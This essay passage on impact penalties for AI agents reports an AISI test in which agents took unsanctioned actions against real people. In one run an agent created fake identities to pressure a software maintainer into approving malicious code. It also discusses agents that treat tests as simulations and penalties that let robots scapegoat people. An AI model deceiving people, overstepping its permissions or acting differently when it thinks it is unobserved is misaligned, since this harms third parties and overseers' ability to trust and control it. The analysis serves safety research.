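The same idea would not work as a fixed discount in a penalty. Take the earlier robot that moves a vase to clear a path, and the one that moves it so that the resident will break it. With the same numbers as before (1 for the goal, 0.1 for the move and 5 for a broken vase), if each also pays a fraction $\delta$ of the charge for her act, both robots score

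$$1 - 0.1 - 5\delta.$$

Both robots move the vase when $\delta$ is below 0.18 and neither does when it is above 0.18, so no value of $\delta$ stops only the robot that uses her as a scapegoat. Telling the robots apart requires looking at why each one acted or what it told her.

Anthropic relies on the model's judgement for such distinctions. It generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation, though it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder for others to check. A penalty is more predictable and easier to check because anyone can read its formula, but the formula can't account for circumstances its designer left out.

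### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

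In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly developed software project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, none of the attempts succeeded and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

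An impact penalty would have scored this case differently depending on how it treats the maintainer's decision. As an invented example, suppose malicious code in the project counts for 100, the fake accounts and messages count for 1, and the agent expects a 20% chance of approval. The table gives the penalty if the maintainer refuses.

| Penalty | How it treats the maintainer | Charge |
|---|---|---|
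| Initial inaction baseline, measured afterwards | Counts what he actually did | 1 |
| Turner's iterative rule | Leaves out his decision | 1 |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, compared at the end | Counts the forecast of his decision | 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 |

Under the initial inaction baseline, the refusal removes almost the whole penalty, because the project ends up as it would have been without the agent. If he had approved the code, the penalty would have been 101. The average over many attempts is again 21, so an agent that plans with this penalty has a reason to hold back. But if developers used it in training, an agent would learn about the full penalty only from attacks that worked.

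Turner's iterative rule would give the agent a penalty of 1 even if the attack had succeeded, which is another case of scapegoating. Hart and Honoré would not excuse the agent, because a person deceived by fake identities doesn't make an informed choice. For the same reason, Anthropic's leniency about free actions would hardly apply.

Rollouts handle the case best, because they penalize the attempt when the agent makes it and don't cancel the penalty after the refusal. But if the agent expects only a 1% chance of approval, the penalty falls to 2, so the penalty for trying to deceive a maintainer is smaller when he is more vigilant. If the agent takes hundreds of steps an hour, a rollout that discounts later events may also miss a reply that takes days.

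The forecast also depends on whether the agent believes the maintainer exists. AISI's technical paper says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation would forecast no effect on anyone, so its penalty would be close to zero. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to act as though side effects will be real, even if it is probably in a test.

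Written rules don't ensure good behavior either, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. An adjustable penalty like the one in the adventure games would also be an imperfect safeguard, because it controls only the long-run rate of bad outcomes. With a target of 5%, it would allow about six bad runs in 122. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* says the method is less suited to rare catastrophes and recommends separate monitoring for them.

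### Doubts about the whole approach

Vaniver, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argued that impact measures don't split the alignment problem into parts that can be solved separately. If a penalty needs an account of what people value, a forecast of how they will react and a definition of free choice, then building it still requires solving much of the original problem.

The tests on language models partly support him. The overseers in the adventure games contribute ethical judgements, and the favours test depends on knowing whose software must not break. SafeLife is evidence against him, because a random goal was enough there. A defender can also reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if it isn't a separate part of the solution. The overseers reduced violations even though they were weaker than the model they were checking.

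Turner later withdrew the list of requirements he had used to grade impact penalties, including his own, so a high grade on that list is weak evidence that a penalty is safe. But the lethal cure and Armstrong's sub-agents remain problems whatever list of requirements someone uses, and handling these counterexamples counts in a penalty's favor.

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that reward shapes a system during training but need not become the finished system's goal. Subtracting an impact penalty from the reward may therefore not produce an agent that wants to have little impact. The agent might learn only to walk around vases, for example, and then be careless near objects it never encountered in training.

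This view weakens both the case for penalties and some of the objections to them. Much of the worry about clinginess and offsetting depends on the agent calculating how to lower its penalty. On Turner's view, a kitchen robot would hide the old jars only if it had done something similar in training and scored better for it. But a capable system may try many strategies in training, and the penalty would still reinforce the bad ones it found. The incentives described in earlier sections are then predictions about what training tends to produce, not about what every trained agent will plan.

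This doubt applies only partly to the penalty in the adventure games, because that penalty isn't used in training. A formula outside the model chooses among the actions, so the penalty doesn't depend on the model being inclined to limit its impact. The protection then depends on the overseers. If they rate a deceptive message the same as the baseline action, the penalty is zero, and the system sends the message whenever the main model rates it as more useful.
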